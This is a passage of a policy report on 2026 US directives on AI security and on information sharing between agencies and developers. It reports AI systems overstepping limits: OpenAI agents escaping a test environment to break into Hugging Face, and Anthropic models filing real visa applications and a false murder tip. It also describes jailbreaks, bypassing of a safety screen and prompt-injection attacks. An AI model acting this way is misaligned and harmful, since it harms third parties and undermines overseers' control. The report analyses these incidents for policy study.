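Section 3(f) of the 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", but the White House did not define "associated guidance". The phrase probably refers to a companion document on the government's own use of AI, because the 2024 memorandum called that document the "associated framework" and section 3(c) of the new text orders a new policy on the same subject. The phrase could also cover internal instructions that agencies wrote to carry out the 2024 memorandum, including any on contacting developers.

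Besides the "ideological mandates", the White House fact sheet criticised "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", meaning the military relied too heavily on one AI supplier. Section 1 of the memorandum adds that bureaucracy had slowed the adoption of AI. These complaints all concern how the government buys and uses AI. The White House did not criticise warnings to developers or voluntary testing, so those provisions probably ended because Trump replaced the whole document, as Shaw had warned he might.

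Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. The text never mentions the Commerce Department, as Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out. (Horizon places technical experts in government jobs.) The omission may simply reflect the memorandum's focus on AI in defence and intelligence agencies. But the memorandum replaced the charter of CAISI, the Commerce body that tests models, without assigning it any tasks.

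### Partnerships with willing companies

Section 4(c) is the closest successor to the 2024 provisions on foreign spying. It gave the Defense Department (which Trump calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA must work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships are supposed to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model on a huge scale without permission to train a copy of its abilities. They "may include":

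- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies could not do alone;
- better physical and cyber protection for data centres;
- technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

Section 4(c) is much more explicit than Biden's general policy of assistance because it specifies who has to act, by when, and what kinds of help to consider.

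The agencies still have a great deal of freedom, because they "shall" develop partnerships but every activity listed is optional. The NSA could comply by running a red-team exercise with one company, without sharing an intelligence report. "Sharing threat intelligence" also doesn't specify a direction, so a partnership in which a developer reported suspicious accounts to the NSA and heard nothing back would fit the wording too.

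Section 4(c) gives the FBI no task, although the FBI director is one of the memorandum's 15 addressees. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum calls for the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. That phrase comes from section 2(a), which aims to get new models to government staff faster. The four agencies in section 4(c) must coordinate their approaches to companies "when practicable", but none is in charge.

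The comparison with defence contractors may be the most useful part of the clause. According to Horizon, the AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already serves those contractors. The NSA could therefore extend that service to AI developers instead of building a new one, and developers would no longer need a Pentagon contract to get similar help. This matters less to the eight AI companies that, according to the White House, agreed in May 2026 to put their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks, since that work may already make them eligible.

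The agencies don't have to announce or report forming a partnership, so they could have met the October deadline without outsiders knowing. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said there were "a lot of conversations happening" with frontier developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies, and his reported remarks were about getting access to their models, so the remarks don't show that the NSA was warning developers about spies.

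### An exception for companies that lose contracts

The 2026 memorandum's only other mention of threat intelligence is in section 3(b), which requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable or change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists this requirement among its main points.

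Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year, and the text lists "threat intelligence sharing" and testing arrangements as examples. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Anthropic is the company most likely to need an exception. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. An exception lets an agency end its main contract with a company in this position while keeping a contractual channel for exchanging threat reports that it might otherwise lose.

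The exception, however, is temporary, applies only to contracts, and gives the company no right to request it. The FBI doesn't need a contract to visit a developer or hand over a tearline, so a company with no government business could still receive a warning that way.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes a bargain in which the government, unable to build frontier models itself, offers their makers contracts, joint research and threat intelligence, and keeps the threat of termination in reserve. This helps explain why the clauses on partnerships and contracts appear in the same document. But it would be a bad reason to withhold a warning from a developer that has fallen out with the Pentagon, because that developer's model, if stolen, would be just as useful to a foreign military.

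### Intelligence priorities and the new annex

Biden's review of intelligence priorities concerned foreign threats to American AI. Section 4(e) of the 2026 memorandum instead directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise threats to the United States from foreign AI, including the technology, its uses and the policies behind it.

Under Biden's order, an analyst might have looked for a foreign country's spy trying to recruit an engineer in California, whereas under Trump's the analyst might study how good that country's models are and which chips they run on. The two subjects overlap when a foreign laboratory builds its model by stealing from an American one, but the findings go to different recipients. Trump told the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing them with allies, and section 4(e) does not mention developers.

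The agencies may still pay as much attention to spying on AI companies as they did before Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum. The rankings of intelligence subjects are in separate secret documents, which the rescission did not rewrite. If officials raised the priority of AI espionage in 2025, it may still be high. If the priority came only from the memorandum's classified annex, it presumably ended with the memorandum, unless a later order restored it.

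Section 3(d) calls for a new classified annex by 3 September 2026, but does not specify who should write it. It describes the subject only as "sensitive national security issues", whereas the 2024 memorandum at least mentioned adversaries' use of AI. The White House would not have to announce the annex, so readers can't tell from the public text whether the White House met the deadline.

If Biden's annex ordered agencies to inform developers about threats, that order presumably lapsed on 5 June. Until a new annex replaced it, agencies may have had only section 4(c), with its optional list, to guide them.

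### Cyber testing under Executive Order 14409

Trump had dealt with testing three days earlier in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August 2026 to set up two things.

They had to develop a classified process for benchmarking how good AI models are at hacking. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA and White House officials.

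The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had already done this in April 2026, when it gave a new model called Mythos to selected organisations, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

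Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, plans to give a model to ten banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could begin as early as 1 September. Thirty days is a maximum, so Halden could offer two days, or none.

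The order does more than the 2024 memorandum to protect a company's secrets. It makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The 2024 clauses on the AI Safety Institute's tests had no comparable list.

But Trump's order gives developers a weaker claim to the results. Biden had required the Institute to share its findings with them, while Trump's order has the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) noted that a company might therefore never learn how its model performed.

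If the NSA found that Halden's model could take over a router, it would usually want Halden to know. Halden could then add safeguards, and it would have little reason to volunteer its next model if it learned nothing from the first test. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was trying out Mythos to assess weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that hopes to use a hacking method has a reason to keep it secret, and the words "as appropriate" let the government decide whether to share it.

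Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, objected that the "covered frontier model" label "isn't voluntary at all". He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test without their developers' help, but the agency can't test an unreleased model until its developer provides access. The order also imposes no duty on a company whose model is labelled, so the company could still refuse to join the framework.

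Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This limits agencies' powers under section 3 but not under other laws. Later in June, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have known that the government had other ways to stop its release.

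The order reduces NIST, CAISI's parent body, to one of several offices the three agencies must consult, and it does not mention CAISI. CAISI still had its own agreements with five developers, so companies could face two sets of voluntary tests for hacking risks, one through Commerce and one under the order. The order doesn't explain how to coordinate the two.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

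Section 2(d) of the order created a new channel for information about software faults. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

AI models can find software flaws so quickly that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up, and several searches may find the same flaw. Gold Eagle collects the reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that qualify go to VINCE, where the person who found the flaw and the software's maker can work on a repair. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run VINCE since 2020, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE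 Takes Flight*.

This could help in a case like the earlier router example, where nobody had to warn the manufacturer. Halden or the NSA could now report the flaw to Gold Eagle, which could tell the manufacturer, but neither would have to. Gold Eagle also can't order the manufacturer to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Gold Eagle's role as mainly coordination.

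The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* compares the clearinghouse to the AI-ISAC, the threat-sharing centre proposed in the AI Action Plan. The White House promised that Gold Eagle would deliver "actionable threat and remediation information" to government and private defenders, but its mechanisms handle software flaws, not espionage.

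Companies also had reason to be cautious about taking part. At the launch, the government had not explained how it would keep their reports confidential or prioritize the flaws. The National Law Review advised them to consider the legal risks before sharing anything, partly because the 2015 cyber-sharing law's protections were temporary.

The Software Engineering Institute's status as a federally funded research and development center may reassure some developers. Such centers are independent organisations that do research for the government, must avoid conflicts of interest, and generally may not compete with private companies. A software maker can therefore send the institute details of a flaw with less fear that a rival will benefit.

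Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown. They still thought it could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. That would be useful, though it falls short of the White House's claim that Gold Eagle would patch software "at a speed and scale never seen before".

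### What happened to each clause

The table compares the public texts. "Dropped" means neither the 2026 memorandum nor Executive Order 14409 contains an equivalent order, although an agency may still do the work under its own authority.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | June 2026 directives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat information for developers | General policy of assistance, with no agency or date | Four agencies must form partnerships, which may include sharing threat intelligence | Changed |
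| Intelligence priorities | Review to improve coverage of foreign threats to American AI | Priority for foreign AI technologies, uses and policies | Changed |
| Critical nodes in the AI supply chain | ODNI lists them, and agencies reduce the risks | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Public guidance on AI cyber threats | Four bodies publish it "where appropriate" | Strategy and baseline security practices for national security agencies, with publication expected | Changed |
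| Main contact for voluntary testing | Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | No equivalent, though Commerce had made its own designation | Dropped |
| Testing for hacking risks | The Institute leads unclassified tests; the NSA builds classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA set up classified benchmarking | Changed |
| Testing for biological and chemical risks | The Institute leads unclassified tests; three bodies plan classified ones | No equivalent | Dropped |
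| Testing for nuclear risks | Energy Department | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Telling a developer that its model is dangerous | The Institute is the main channel and must share its own pre-release findings | Agencies share cyber assessments "as appropriate" | Changed |
| Sending test results to the Institute within 30 days | Required, subject to secrecy rules | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Yearly report to the president on testing | Required from the Institute and the Energy Department | No equivalent | Dropped |
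| Developers' freedom to refuse tests | Testing is voluntary | Access is voluntary, and section 3 authorises no licensing | Kept |
| Classified annex | Issued with the memorandum | New one due by 3 September 2026 | Unknown |

Losing the 30-day rule may make little difference to agencies that already work with CAISI, because they can still exchange results through TRAINS, the taskforce set up in November 2024. But a presidential order no longer requires reluctant agencies to share their results.

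The reports may be a bigger loss. The 2026 memorandum has no substitute for the yearly reports on testing or the broader progress reports that Biden required from seven bodies. These reports gave the White House a regular chance to notice unfinished work, though outsiders were never likely to see them.

Section 5(e) of the 2026 memorandum might produce something useful to developers. It requires a joint strategy on AI risk and baseline security practices by 3 October 2026, and it refers to a White House review "prior to publication". The strategy and practices are meant for national security agencies, but a company could use advice on protecting model weights just as easily. It would learn less about attackers, because the clause does not require an account of known threats.

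Biological and chemical testing now depends on CAISI's agreements with developers and on whatever other agencies choose to do. Horizon noted that in mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had suggested that the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence community might do such testing, but neither June directive assigned it to any of them. Horizon also cited a prediction by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, that AI would soon cause as much alarm in biology as Mythos had in cybersecurity. Many people doubt this, but if Ball is right, the government will need tests that Trump's directives do not require.

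Nguyen wrote that Biden had sent testing to a civilian standards body and that Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". This is only partly true of the 2026 memorandum. Its testing provisions cover AI that the government uses, and Biden had also left that testing to the agencies concerned. The larger change is that the 2026 memorandum does not mention testing whether a commercial model could endanger the public. Executive Order 14409 moves some of that work to security agencies, but only for hacking risks.

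Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, saw "more continuity than change" in policy for national security agencies. He was mainly discussing military AI and human responsibility for its use. His description fits information sharing less well, since only the voluntary principle in the table survived unchanged. His other point, that people may not trust this White House to follow its own text, applies more directly. Under section 4(c), a developer might let government experts probe its data centre or help vet its staff. It would have to trust them with what they learned while the Defense Department was in a legal fight with one of its competitors.

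### The framework from August 2026

According to CBS News, a White House official said in early August that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework. On 4 August, officials discussed it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini, who reported on the meeting, called the document a draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final. The White House had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

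The government already had some experience of early access. It had worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government a cybersecurity model in advance. Both cases came before the August meeting, so they do not show that the new framework was working. Defense One wrote that Kosiba's comments did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that companies had begun providing models through it.

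Coverage also has a gap, because the White House told major developers in August that the framework would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The NSA can test such a model as soon as it is public, but by then it may be too late to act on the results. Although a developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, it can't recall downloaded copies.

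Staffing could also limit the programme. When Horizon reviewed the order in June, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury had little experience with AI policy. The NSA has far more technical expertise, which may increase its influence over a framework the three agencies are supposed to run together.

Most of the criticism concerned secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepted that the government should review powerful models before release but called for public thresholds and time limits. De Mooy pointed out that export rules have long used published measures, such as encryption key length, while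 officials kept their assessment methods secret.

Her proposal would let a developer work out in advance whether the government was likely to want its model. The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how well it can hack, but a public measure based on it could serve as a first screen, with secret tests to settle the harder cases. The US government had already used a computing threshold in the reporting rules of Executive Order 14110.

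Semafor's *View* was more sympathetic to the White House. It argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which officials would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and results, but a weaker one to hide how long a review takes or how a developer can dispute a decision, since a foreign government would gain little from knowing either.

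The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) raised the separate objection that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be valuable to a company.

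The Federation wanted NIST to publish such criteria, and the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess the tests. It argued that these centres have the necessary expertise and no financial stake in the result, because they don't depend on developers' money. They would be less clearly independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them.

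## What have agencies and developers told each other in practice?

Agencies have told developers about faults in their products and about Chinese companies that copy their models. Developers have told agencies about foreign hackers using their models and, in 2026, about their own AI systems entering other organisations' computers. In the public cases, no agency warned a particular developer about a spy, although the White House had advertised that kind of help in October 2024. Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies, which have often not said when they told the government.

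### Faults that CAISI found

The clearest example of an agency giving a developer useful information came from voluntary testing. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for a user. CAISI kept testing after the public release and found two security flaws. That September, OpenAI reported that a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was working on and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

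The flaws looked harmless at first because OpenAI's other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. That figure doesn't include the time CAISI took to report them.

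Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart had attacked the software that screens requests to Anthropic's models for dangerous content. They got past it with false notes claiming a human had already reviewed a request. They also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the software did not detect them. This second finding led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that fault.

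Both companies benefited from looking cooperative, but they admitted faults that outsiders didn't know about, so there is little reason to doubt the faults were real. The accounts are less reliable as a sample of everything CAISI reported, because a developer is unlikely to publicise a fault it couldn't fix or a result it disputed.

### Distillation attacks

The NSA was already advising organisations on AI security before the 2024 memorandum. In April 2024 it issued guidance on deploying AI systems safely with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, and a similar group wrote the May 2025 advice on training data. Both documents gave general advice that any organisation using AI could follow. The government eventually became much more specific about distillation attacks.

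Developers spoke up first. In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Executives from both companies also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about attacks from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That committee is part of Congress, not an intelligence agency, and it is not public when the companies first gave agencies their evidence.

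On 23 April 2026 the White House science office sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, committed the administration to sharing information with American AI companies about distillation campaigns, including "the tactics employed and actors involved", as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. This was closer to a promise of warnings than anything in the published text of the 2024 memorandum. But it covered only one threat, and Kratsios did not say which agency would share the information or by when. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the sharing as planned.

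Less than five months later, the government published the information he had promised. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

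The advisory describes how such a campaign works. American developers restrict access from China, so the company buys premium subscriptions in bulk and sends its requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. It spreads the requests over many accounts and cloud services, and software switches to another route if a developer blocks one. The company also checks the answers for signs that the developer has tampered with them.

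A developer can look for accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. This would make the stolen data less valuable, but a false alarm would leave an honest customer paying for worse answers.

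The advisory's main strength is that it covers several developers. Anthropic can study suspicious use of Claude, but it can't normally see whether the company responsible is also copying OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies listed which models each Chinese company had used and what it wanted from them, such as coding or mathematical skills. A developer could use that list to decide which of its products to watch most closely.

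However, the agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The dates may come from a careless summary of a longer campaign, but the error would make it harder for a developer to match the list against its own records.

It is also unclear how much of this was new to the developers. The agencies may have taken many of the details from the companies' own reports. Their description of how Chinese companies check for tampered answers more likely came from intelligence, since a developer could hardly see those checks in its own logs. The agencies may also have briefed developers privately before September.

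Because the agencies published the advisory, DeepSeek could read it too. A company that learns that round-the-clock use looks suspicious can program its accounts to take breaks. The agencies could have given the warning signs only to developers and still publicly named the Chinese companies to pressure them.

The agencies also urged developers to share intelligence with each other, which may create legal problems because competitors who exchange information can violate antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April, according to Just Security, that developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. In 2014, federal regulators said that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. The Just Security author's organisation had asked for the same assurance about distillation.

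Congress was considering more formal arrangements. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would create a voluntary, confidential way for developers to report distillation to the government. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal for NIST to write guidance on defending against distillation.

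Developers kept raising the issue, and in September they were warning the authorities about foreign buyers of other people's logged conversations with AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. A developer can do little about this alone, because the conversations took place on legitimate accounts and the logs are sold elsewhere. Investigators may be able to find the sellers.

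### Warnings that stay secret

The public would probably never learn of a successful warning about a spy, because announcing it could expose the source, as in the earlier Halden example. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that agencies failed to warn developers.

Even routine exchanges can be hard for the public to see. In January 2024, some developers began giving the Commerce Department safety test results and other information under Executive Order 14110, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department declined to name the companies that had to comply. Court cases make some alleged thefts public. In 2024, the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, but an indictment doesn't show whether anyone warned the company beforehand.

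Repeated requests and promises are better evidence that sharing was limited. Anthropic asked for channels to the intelligence community in March 2025. The White House promised to share information on distillation in April 2026, and in June it ordered agencies to form partnerships that might include threat intelligence. There would have been less need for these steps if developers were already getting regular, useful warnings. But developers may have received some warnings and still wanted more.

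### An espionage campaign run with Claude

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. They had divided the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

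Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. It wrote that over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It did not name the authorities or list the information it gave them. If this is accurate, officials heard about the campaign within about ten days of detection and nearly two months before the public did.

The government would have had difficulty getting this information elsewhere. An agency watching the victims' networks might see the break-ins, but Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions and how much of the work the model did. Anthropic's public report was less useful to other defenders because it included no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that they could search for in their own systems. Anthropic may have given those to agencies privately.

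The report also served Anthropic's interests by presenting the company as alert to foreign threats. But it showed that hackers had got past the safeguards on the company's own product, and Anthropic could have kept quiet about that.

### The Hugging Face attack

By the summer of 2026, developers also had to report what their own systems had done. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents in an isolated test environment, but they had found a way onto the internet.

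Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed much of the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August:

- **26 May:** The agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.
- **4 July:** The agents cause an outage inside OpenAI. The company patches the flaw they have been using and reports it to the software's maker.
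- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents. OpenAI gets in touch, not knowing that the agents are its own.
- **19 July:** OpenAI finds that agents have attacked its own systems and starts cancelling stolen credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it has found. Hugging Face has already done so, because the attackers used them, and OpenAI realises that it is responsible.
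- **21 July:** OpenAI announces this publicly.

The date OpenAI first told a US agency about the breach is not public. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed person told the reporters that OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. That could mean 16 July, when OpenAI learned that someone had attacked Hugging Face, or 20 July, when it learned who was responsible. If OpenAI waited until 20 July, agencies first heard from it at least a week after the attack ended.

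Hugging Face may have told them sooner. It declined to comment to Business Standard, and the FBI declined to comment on the incident (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

The earlier signs matter more than those four days in July. OpenAI knew in late May that agents it meant to keep offline had reached the internet, and there is no public evidence that it told the government then. The company conceded in August that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If OpenAI had told an agency in May, the agency would not have known that Hugging Face was in danger, but it could have asked what else the agents could reach and pressed OpenAI to close the gap.

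OpenAI missed some of the other signs, so it could not have passed them on. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He thought catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what its August report described.

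The Straits Times also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In at least one, involving the software repository RubyGems, employees apparently didn't know at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible. This points to poor monitoring more than concealment, but the effect on the government is similar, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers or the victim may find out first.

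In mid-September OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting cases in which its models act against the company's intentions, and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). OpenAI could still decide what to report and when.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's October disclosures involved much less serious incidents but drew a much stronger reaction from the White House. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 visa applications, all incomplete. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers*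 (PJ Media, 2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, though other reports gave the months without a year. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had hacked its systems.

Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The next day, it contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Trump had announced that week.

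Another Claude model had submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a public website on 18 July. A spam filter stopped it before homicide investigators in Philadelphia saw it. According to PJ Media, police said that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told them on 7 October, nine days after finding it and 81 days after it was sent.

Of the total delay, 72 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the cases, and nine more passed before the company reported them. Anthropic had begun reviewing records of its models' tests in July, starting with hacking tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It found these less serious cases after extending the review to tests where the models were allowed online. A rule requiring companies to report immediately would shorten the nine days, but developers would have to check their tests sooner to shorten the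 other 72.

### How long each side took

The table compares the delays in the best-documented cases.

| Case | Who told whom | Delay after discovery | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI told OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI |
| Weak points in Claude's safeguards, 2025 | CAISI and its British counterpart told Anthropic | Not public | Anthropic |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Anthropic told unnamed authorities | About ten days or less | Anthropic |
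| Distillation since late 2024 | NSA, CISA and FBI told everyone in September 2026 | Not public | The advisory |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities | About a week or less | OpenAI and an unnamed source |
| False murder tip, July 2026 | Anthropic told Philadelphia police | Nine days | Philadelphia police |
| Visa applications, disclosed October 2026 | Anthropic told the State Department | About two weeks or less | A State Department official and the task force |

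None of these figures suggests that a developer withheld a discovery for months, but the table includes only incidents that became public, so it would omit any that a company successfully hid. The three government rows are even less informative because they don't show when officials first had the information. An intelligence agency that had known about DeepSeek's campaign for a year would look the same as one that had learned of it in August.

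### The October demand

On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They said this was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate late notification. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

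The statement was worded like an order but lacked most of the details an order would include. The leaders did not define an incident, say who should receive the reports, or set any time limit more precise than "immediately". A developer could reasonably wonder whether it had to report every mistaken web form or only serious break-ins. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement also mentioned no penalty.

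The statement's legal basis was also weak. The leaders cited a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers, apparently the White House accord of late September, which Trump had called "morally binding". But they addressed all AI companies, including those that had not signed the accord. They cited no statute in October, whereas the 2023 reporting rules had rested on the Defense Production Act. A developer that ignored the statement would not clearly be breaking a law, though it would risk angering the White House, which could matter a good deal to a company with government contracts.

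The following week, at its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, but that deadline is not specific to the reporting system.

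On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including during training. The practices could help a company decide in advance whom to call and what records to keep, but they are voluntary.

In mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. In early December, after the task force met AI companies, the White House said the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee would meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Those dates concern the September accord. None of these steps gave developers an incident reporting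 form, a reporting deadline or a legal duty to report.

Limiting liability may encourage more reporting than another warning would. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to investigate fully before telling the task force anything. The existing legal protection for sharing cyber threat indicators might not cover a report about false visa applications. If agencies promised not to use early reports against the companies that made them, developers would have less reason to wait, but too broad a promise could also protect a company whose carelessness caused the harm.

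## Who in government is the developers' main contact now, and who should be?

AI developers no longer have a single main contact in the US government. The Commerce Department's testing center still examines new models with their developers' consent. The NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to need extra review. Since October 2026, a White House task force has coordinated the government's dealings with AI companies. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Commerce Secretary and senior White House officials made the decisions, and the center's tests seem to have had little effect on those decisions.

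### The Center in 2026

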